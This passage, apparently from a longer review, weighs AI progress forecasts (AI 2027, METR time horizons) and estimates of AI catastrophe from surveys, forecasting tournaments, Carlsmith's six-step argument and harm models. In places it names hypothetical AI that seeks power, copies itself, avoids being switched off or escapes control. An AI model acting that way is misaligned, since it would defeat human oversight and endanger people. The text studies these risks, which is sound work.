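The evidence for the speed-up is also uncertain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations. Lorica reports that the estimated acceleration ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' systems are included. If 80% of the 1.4-times acceleration came from AI, the speed-up due to AI would be about 1.3 times instead of 1.7.

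Tom Davidson, who also models AI progress, thought the METR report was strong evidence that AI would soon automate AI research, but only moderate evidence that a rapid acceleration to superintelligence would follow (*Updates from METR report*, Davidson, 2026). AI researchers need computing power for their experiments, and a twofold speed-up without a shortage of computing power doesn't rule out a shortage later. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how many other forecasters reconsidered their dates in the same weeks. They were responding to the same report, so they provide little independent confirmation.

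### How the forecast compares with progress so far

METR published new measurements on 20 November. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, concluded that the abilities most relevant to AI research were improving fast and becoming harder to measure. In the interview published in August, AXRP's host, who worked at METR when it was recorded, gave the latest 50% time horizon as about 14 hours. Lifland thought it had been about two hours a year earlier. Early in the year, a METR forecaster wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that forecasts made a month before seemed much too cautious.

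These measurements don't settle whether the time horizon is growing exponentially or faster. The 80% time horizon, which the April 2025 model used, had reached three hours by April 2026. Before adding any speed-up from AI research, the accelerating curve gives 2.4 hours for that month, and steady doubling every 4.5 months gives 1.9. Progress was faster than both. Steady doubling every 3.5 months, the pace METR had found since the start of 2024, gives 3.3 hours, so a faster exponential fits at least as well as the accelerating curve. Starting from 15 minutes in March 2025, that exponential would reach Lifland's 20,000 hours at the end of 2029, about 20 months after the accelerating curve does.

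Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* supports the accelerating curve for software tasks whose results are easy to check, because an AI that keeps finding and fixing its own mistakes can continue almost indefinitely. The curve may not hold for other kinds of work. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked AI systems to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. The systems also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Getting from a superhuman coder to a superhuman researcher depends on this kind of judgement, and time horizons on software tasks are weak evidence of it. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* objects that people who share METR's graph often use it to suggest that AI may soon replace much of the world's knowledge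 work.

AI 2027 looks better when compared with other forecasts. In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared several groups' predictions with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters, who have excellent records in predicting geopolitical events, were among those who underestimated AI most. They expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined yearly revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but the two passed $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of more than a thousand AI researchers, the median prediction was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as one of the Millennium Prize problems, in about 2054. By October 2026, AI had solved hundreds of important open problems. Todd ranks AI 2027 among the most accurate forecasts and thinks company leaders were generally the only group that was too optimistic, and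 only slightly.

This is evidence in the authors' favour, but it amounts to fewer independent tests than it seems. Revenue, programming scores and mathematics all improved because AI improved quickly, so anyone who expected fast progress would have done well on most of them. The comparison also can't separate the model from its authors' judgement. Kokotajlo chose 2027 before the model existed, and correcting the model moved it away from that date. If a superhuman researcher does arrive in 2027, more of the credit should go to Kokotajlo's intuition than to the 10% curve.

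titotal's critique has held up well as a judgement of the model. titotal had warned that even AI 2027's wide ranges were too narrow, and that precise yearly forecasts could leave people unprepared for something stranger. Less than 18 months later, the team's improved model gave under 4% to the speed-up that METR's figures implied. But weak support for an early date was never evidence for a late one, and anyone who read the critique as a reason to expect slow progress was mistaken. The authors' most modest claim, that 2027 was plausible enough to prepare for, has survived better than their equations.

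Almost a million people visited the AI 2027 website in the first few weeks, and team members spoke at Harvard, the Federation of American Scientists and OpenAI. JD Vance, the US vice-president, told the New York Times columnist Ross Douthat in May 2025 that he had read the scenario. That shows attention at a high level, but it is weaker evidence of influence than Mansholt's letter about World3, in which he cited the model as a reason for a change of policy.

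## Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe

The AI 2027 team forecast when AI would overtake human researchers. There is no trend to extrapolate for the chance that such an AI would then kill or permanently disempower humanity. Researchers have instead estimated it by asking people for their own estimates, by multiplying the probabilities of the steps in an argument, and by modelling one kind of harm at a time.

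### One survey, four wordings

AI Impacts ran the largest survey of AI researchers in the autumn of 2023. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart et al., 2024) reports the answers of 2,778 people who had recently published at six leading AI conferences and journals, 15% of those contacted. To test how much wording mattered, the team randomly assigned each person one of three questions about extinction. Nearly everyone also divided 100% probability among long-run outcomes from extremely good to extremely bad.

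| What people estimated | Answers | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI causes human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 1,321 | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within 100 years | 655 | 5% | 14.4% |
| The same, because humans cannot control advanced AI | 661 | 10% | 19.4% |
| An "extremely bad" outcome, if AI comes to outperform people at every task | 2,704 | 5% | 9.0% |

The median estimate of the probability of extinction through loss of control of AI was twice the median for extinction from AI by any route. This is inconsistent, because loss of control is only one of those routes. Different people answered each question, so nobody contradicted themselves, but the 2022 survey had found the same gap, which makes chance an unlikely explanation. Naming a cause in the question may make the disaster easier to imagine.

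The means are far above the medians because a minority gave very high answers. A writer can therefore cite either the median of 5% or the mean of 14.4% from the same 655 people. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), a review of the dangers of AI, quotes the 14.4% and calls it "extinction risk", although the question also covered disempowerment.

Between the 2022 and 2023 surveys, OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4, and researchers' forecast of when AI would outperform people at every task moved 13 years earlier. Their median estimates of the probability of extinction did not change. It seems more likely that many had a rough sense of "small but not negligible" and wrote down a round number than that they thought faster progress made no difference to the danger. Grace and colleagues acknowledge that AI researchers have no known skill at forecasting, and that the large effects of question wording are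 evidence against the answers' accuracy.

### Who gets asked

The choice of respondents can matter even more than the wording. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) describes a survey in which the audience at a Harvard event on the subject answered nearly the same question. Before the event, the median answer was in the 40–60% range, about ten times the researchers' figure. Most of the difference probably comes from who chooses to attend such an event. The organisers also added a condition that AI development continues "unimpeded", offered ranges instead of a blank space, and asked the question more than two years later.

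AI researchers are not a neutral sample either. In the AI Impacts survey, those who had thought more about AI risk gave higher estimates. Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, found that many highly skilled AI experts had little exposure to the basic concepts of AI safety. These results could mean that people become worried once they know the arguments, or that only worried people bother to learn them, and a single survey cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

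Estimates by well-known individuals cover almost the whole range from 0 to 100%. *The AI Risk Spectrum* lists Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, at below 0.01% and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy at 99.9%. But such lists mix answers to different questions. In *Is The World Ending?*, Anderson (2026) quotes two estimates that one person could hold at once: Evan Hubinger of Anthropic gives a more than 10% chance that AI will kill all humans within a decade, and Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, gives a 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly".

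### A tournament to change people's minds

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute recruited 89 superforecasters and 80 specialists for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, to find out whether people who disagreed about such risks could persuade each other. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), most superforecasters earned the title by finishing near the top of earlier geopolitical forecasting contests.

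Participants first made their forecasts alone, then discussed them with people of their own type, and then in mixed teams. They could revise their numbers at each stage. Teammates voted on who had given the most useful explanations, and the winners received cash. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023), a study by the economist Matt Clancy that uses the results, says participants typically spent dozens of hours on the exercise.

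In the interview *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, who helped run the tournament, gave its results for AI. At the start, the AI experts put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the superforecasters put it at 0.5%. By the end, their estimates were 3% and 0.38%. The gap had roughly halved in percentage points, but the experts' estimate was still about eight times the superforecasters'. Karger was not sure that debate had caused the change, since the experts might have been responding to news about AI safety.

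Some of the debates stalled because an expert would cite the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate and a superforecaster would reply that one philosopher's opinion was not evidence. Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, offer a more general explanation. Forecasts should have converged over four months if participants were weighing evidence carefully, but not if they were looking for confirmation of what they already thought, especially on questions where nobody would ever prove them wrong. In support, the team found that the participants most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the next few years. These participants also overestimated how worried the others were.

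That evidence also fits a more flattering explanation. If AI progress is exponential, someone who expects disaster in 2060 and someone who expects none may make almost the same forecasts for 2025, just as the two versions of the reservoir model gave almost the same results before their turning point.

The Forecasting Research Institute then brought together 22 people who disagreed strongly about AI risk and asked them to find out why. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the concerned group put the probability of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 at 20%, and the sceptics put it at 0.12%. The participants spent perhaps 50 to 100 hours on the project and, in Karger's view, came to understand each other's arguments well. They also searched for events before 2030 that would bring their estimates closer together. The best one they found would be expected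 to close only about 1 percentage point of a gap that had started at about 25.

For example, the sceptics would raise their estimate from 0.1% to 1% if an independent evaluator such as METR concluded that AI could copy itself, gather resources and avoid being switched off. But they thought there was only about a 1% chance of such a finding, so on average they expected their estimate to change by less than a hundredth of a percentage point.

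Yet both groups thought AI would probably exceed human abilities at nearly all economically important work by 2100. The sceptics put the chance of a set of very bad outcomes from AI, including extinction, at 30% over the next thousand years, and the concerned group put it at 40%. So much of the dispute was about when such outcomes might happen, but the cut-off at 2100 made it look like a dispute about whether AI is dangerous at all. A government that believed the sceptics would still have a reason to work on safety, though less reason to hurry.

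### Whether anyone is good at this

By mid-2025 the outcomes of 38 of the tournament's 172 questions were known. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* reports that superforecasters and experts did about equally well on them, and much better than educated members of the public. Both superforecasters and experts had underestimated AI progress. Their similar accuracy removes the simplest reason for trusting one group over the other, but it is little help in judging their extinction estimates, because predicting a benchmark score three years ahead may be a different skill from estimating the risk of extinction.

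Waiting will not settle the disagreement either. A 3% chance of human extinction by AI by 2100 implies a 97% chance of avoiding it, and a 0.38% chance implies 99.62%. If people are still here in 2100, that will favour the lower estimate by only 1.03 to 1.

Karger's team also asked several hundred members of the public, whose median estimate for extinction by AI was 2%. The researchers then showed the same people the known odds of eight or ten rare events and asked again. The median fell to one in 30 million, about 600,000 times lower. When the team later left the rarest events off the list, several people chose the lowest number still on it. These people seem to have had no firm estimate that better questions could have revealed, only a feeling that the risk was small, and they seem to have based their numbers on whatever they were shown. Experts may be less easily swayed, but Karger said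 in 2024 that nobody had yet tested them this way.

### The panels of 2025 and 2026

The institute has surveyed a standing panel of experts and superforecasters since June 2025. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, a survey from May and June 2026, it asked about a catastrophe in which AI kills more than a tenth of humanity within five years. It asked for separate answers depending on how fast AI progresses up to 2030. In the slow case AI is only a capable assistant, and in the rapid case it matches or surpasses the best humans at both mental and physical work. The experts' medians were:

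| AI progress up to 2030 | Catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | 0.08% | 1% | 2% |
| Rapid | 1% | 5% | 10% |

If these were the only two possibilities, someone who gave rapid progress a 25% chance would estimate a 4% risk by 2100, and someone who gave it a 75% chance would estimate 8%. Asking for conditional estimates is better than asking only for p(doom), because it separates disagreement about the speed of progress, which people can check in 2030, from disagreement about danger. In the 2022 tournament, AI experts put the probability of a catastrophe of this size at 12% and superforecasters put it at about 2%, so the newer answers are within the range of those estimates.

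The panel gave much higher odds to smaller disasters. The median expert thought there was a 62% chance that AI would cause an event with at least 50 deaths or $100 billion in damage by 2050. Superforecasters, who usually give lower risk estimates than experts, said 70%, while the public said 35%.

*Prioritizing risks from AI* summarises a survey of 272 experts with a more alarming result. For 18 of 24 kinds of AI risk, the experts put the chance of a catastrophe by 2030 at 10% or more. A catastrophe meant more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or intangible harm on the scale of a civilization. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be 85%. If they would all happen together or not at all, it would be 10%. The institute's panel gave at most 25% for its own $100 billion event by 2031, so either the two groups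 disagree badly or the people in the larger survey often had the same disaster in mind for several risks.

Survey results can be misreported even when the question is sound. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel what share of its members would say in 2030 that AI had followed a rapid path, and the average answer was 23%. The report presented this as a 23% probability of rapid progress. Readers objected, and the institute corrected the wording (comments on *Introducing LEAP*, 2025). A panel certain that progress would be slow could still expect 23% of its members to misjudge it as rapid.

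### Carlsmith's six steps

In a 2021 report, Joseph Carlsmith, a philosopher then at Open Philanthropy, split the argument that power-seeking AI will cause a catastrophe by 2070 into six claims. He estimated the probability of each claim, assuming the earlier ones were true.

| Claim | Estimate | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| People can affordably build AI that makes plans and outperforms humans at important tasks | 65% | 65% |
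| They have strong incentives to build it | 80% | 52% |
| Safe versions are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some unsafe systems seek power and do more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| This grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| That loss is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Multiplying Carlsmith's six estimates gives about 5%. Doubling both of the 40% figures and keeping the other four gives 20.6%. Smaller disagreements also compound, as they did for smoke from burning cities. Carlsmith gave one claim 65%, and nobody could show that a figure a fifth higher, 78%, is wrong. Raising every estimate except the last by a fifth gives 12.8%, and lowering them by a fifth gives 1.7%. In 2022 he raised his overall figure to more than 10%, which is within that range.

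The middle column is useful because it lets people compare their estimates item by item, which surveys rarely allow. Two people who put the probability of catastrophe at 1% and 20% can go through the list and find that they differ mainly over, say, whether governments would stop a dangerous system in time.

Multiplying the probabilities of successive steps can also understate the risk. Suppose someone gives each of six steps a 60% chance, which makes the product 4.7%. But suppose that person really thinks the world is equally likely to be fragile, with a 90% chance for every step, or robust, with a 30% chance for every step. Each step taken alone still has an average chance of 60%, but the chance of all six is 27%. If the first five steps happened, they would be strong evidence that the world is fragile, so the right probability for the sixth would be about 90%, not 60%. Carlsmith asked for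 each probability given the earlier steps, which avoids this error if people can do it. That is hard, because they have to imagine a world in which AI has already done a trillion dollars of damage and judge what a person there would believe.

The structure of an argument can raise or lower the estimated probability of disaster. Splitting a disaster into more steps tends to lower the estimate, because few people give any step a 99% chance. Listing things that must all go right can raise it. If there are six, and each gets a generous 90% chance, the chance of failure is 47%.

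Carlsmith's total also covers only one route to disaster. It leaves out the use of AI to build biological weapons, wars that AI helps to start, and anything after 2070. An independent route with its own 5% chance would raise the total to nearly 10%. People often quote his 5% beside figures that do cover everything that could go wrong with AI.

### Models of particular harms

Cybercrime happens every day, so modellers can start from counts of real attacks. In December 2025 SaferAI, a French nonprofit, published nine models of AI-assisted cyberattack. Each splits an attack into stages and estimates how AI changes the number of attackers, how often they attack, how often they succeed, and how much damage they do. The team had measured scores for AI systems on hacking tasks, but no measurement of how those scores relate to a real attacker's chance of success, so it asked experts to estimate this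 and also had language models play the part of experts. A computer then drew thousands of values from the ranges they gave to produce a range for the result.

An invented example shows how such a model works. If 100 criminal groups each make 10 attacks a year, 5% succeed, and each success costs the victim $2 million, the yearly loss is $100 million. If AI raises all four numbers by half, the loss is about five times as large. If experts can say only that AI multiplies each number by somewhere between one and two, the loss could be anywhere from $100 million to $1.6 billion. Researchers can still use the model to identify which number to study next, and they can test it against next year's losses.

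The Forecasting Research Institute's panel forecast such losses directly. Americans reported losing $10.3 billion to cybercrime in 2022 and nearly $21 billion in 2025, according to the FBI. For 2031, the median expert expected $46 billion if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, with a one-in-four chance of $93 billion or more in the rapid case. These forecasts are oddly modest. Losses grew by about 27% a year from 2022 to 2025, and the same growth would bring them to about $87 billion in 2031, so the median expert expected growth to slow even in the rapid case. The experts may have had good reasons for this, such as better defences. But anyone can compare their forecasts with the past trend, and there is no similar comparison for an estimate of extinction.

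There is much less data on biological weapons. In 2025 the institute asked biosecurity experts and superforecasters about the risk of a human-caused epidemic, accidental or deliberate, that kills more than 100,000 people. The median expert put the risk at 0.3% a year, rising to 1.5% if AI matched a team of leading virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. Over 25 years, those rates come to 7% and 31%. Most participants expected AI to reach that level only after 2030, but a test that same year found that it already had. The effect of this on the risk is still a matter of expert judgement, and a high score on a written test may not help much in a laboratory. The experts also thought that safeguards on AI and on companies that make DNA to order could bring the risk back down to about 0.4%, so governments could use the estimates to choose precautions.

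### The Lancet Commission's pyramid

In October 2026 a commission of 37 experts, set up by the medical journal *The Lancet*, published a ranking of 17 threats to health this century, measured in disability-adjusted life years, or years of healthy life lost to illness, disability and early death. The commission estimated best and worst cases for 204 countries and territories, and the difference between them is the loss that policy could prevent (Benton, 2026, *Nuclear war and malicious use of AI could end humanity by 2100*). Dockrill (2026), in *Experts Identified The Gravest Health Threats Facing Humanity*, reports that obesity came first among the ordinary threats, with 23.1 billion years, and that a billion years is equivalent to two Covid-19 pandemics.

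The commission put malicious use of AI and nuclear war at the top of its pyramid, in a separate tier for threats with "extinction potential". Unlike obesity, human extinction has no record to model, so the commission took its odds of extinction by AI from forecasters. Anderson traces the figures, 0.4% and 3%, to the 2022 tournament. Press accounts differ on whether the two threats have a figure in healthy years. Anderson writes that all 17 threats exceed a billion, while Dockrill says this only of the other 15.

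Extinction would take roughly 280 billion healthy years of life, assuming 8 billion people with perhaps 35 such years left each. A 0.4% chance of that is an expected loss of 1.1 billion years, which barely passes the commission's threshold. A 3% chance is an expected loss of 8.4 billion, about a third of the figure for obesity. AI therefore ranks first only if extinction is treated as worse than the sum of the lives it would cut short. Many people would accept that moral judgement because extinction also prevents all later lives, but it does not follow from the forecasts.

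The commission's figures were also four years old. The tournament ended in October 2022, a month before ChatGPT appeared, and its participants underestimated AI progress. They might well give higher numbers today, since the 2026 panel thought rapid progress would make a catastrophe about five times as likely as slow progress would. They had also forecast extinction by any kind of AI, including AI that escapes control, whereas the commission's category was malicious use. CSIS's *Dr. Chris Murray, IHME*, the page for an interview with the commission's co-chair, called malicious AI a "wildcard", which seems fairer than ranking it.

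### Too unreliable for policy, or unavoidable

In 2024 the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that governments should not base policy on probabilities of extinction by AI. They wrote that the estimates rest on personal judgement, because there are no similar past events to count and no well-tested theory to calculate from. Nobody can check whether a forecaster is any good at judging events that almost never happen. They also thought several biases might push the published numbers up. One is that people who study a danger for a living tend to be those who already believed in it. They further argued that a government that restricts what people may do owes them reasons they could accept, and that a forecaster's hunch is not such a reason.

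The tournament supports most of this. The drop in the public's estimate from 2% to one in 30 million is strong evidence that its estimates are unreliable. The point about bias is less certain. Karger said some of the most worried experts may have been too busy to take part, which would have lowered the experts' figure. At least three superforecasters declined because they thought the risks were not real, which would have raised the superforecasters' figure.

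Karger answers such criticism much as the World3 and AI 2027 teams answered theirs. He argues that officials rely on forecasts anyway, and that a government that does nothing about extinction by AI has in effect judged the chance too low to matter. He suggests checking whether a decision changes depending on which group's figures are used, and does not ask anyone to believe the tournament's numbers.

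Suppose a safety measure would cut the chance of a catastrophe by a tenth, and a government values avoiding the catastrophe at $100 trillion, roughly a year's world output. The most it should pay is:

| Chance of catastrophe | Source of the figure | Most the measure is worth |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | AI experts | $300 billion |
| 0.38% | Superforecasters | $38 billion |
| 1 in 30 million | The public, after seeing the odds of rare events | About $330,000 |

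Whether the experts or the superforecasters are right matters for a measure that costs $100 billion, but not for one that costs $1 billion. For example, Rodriguez told Karger that the choice of group made very large differences to the results of Clancy's study of whether faster science is worth its dangers. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) instead examines how high a probability of doom a well-meaning planner would accept in exchange for faster growth.

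The reply is a good answer to the idea that a government can avoid probabilities altogether. It is a weaker answer to Narayanan and Kapoor's main point, because the last row of the table is also somebody's estimate. Anyone who uses the first two rows and ignores the last has chosen which forecasters to trust, and the arithmetic cannot justify that choice. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument is strongest against expensive or coercive policies that are worthwhile only if the probability is high, and weak against cheap ones, such as testing models for dangerous abilities, which most of the forecasters would probably support given their own estimates. Karger suspected that people whose risk estimates differ tenfold might agree on many such policies, though the tournament did not include questions about this.

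Officials have made little visible use of these estimates. Karger observed that people at congressional hearings on AI tend to assume the risk is big enough to matter without saying how big it is. He also recalled an interview in which Lina Khan, then head of the US Federal Trade Commission, said she was optimistic about the risk of extinction from AI and, when pressed for a number, said "maybe like 15%". Her calling this optimistic suggests that she did not mean the figure literally.

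Campaigners quote the numbers far more often. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a treaty proposal, cites a survey in which 38% of researchers gave at least a 10% chance to an extremely bad outcome, as evidence of a "broad consensus" that the threat is significant. The figure is correct, and 70% of the researchers who answered a question about priorities wanted more emphasis on safety research. But 68% of researchers thought good outcomes more likely than bad ones, and they were divided over whether AI progress should be slower or faster, so the survey is poor support for a halt.

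Lawmakers have mostly regulated AI without specifying a probability of catastrophe. California's 2025 law on the most advanced AI systems defines a catastrophic risk by the size of the harm (more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage, from a single incident) and requires only that the risk be "foreseeable and material". Under the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, developers are expected to estimate how likely and how severe the largest risks are, but they can give these estimates in words instead of numbers.
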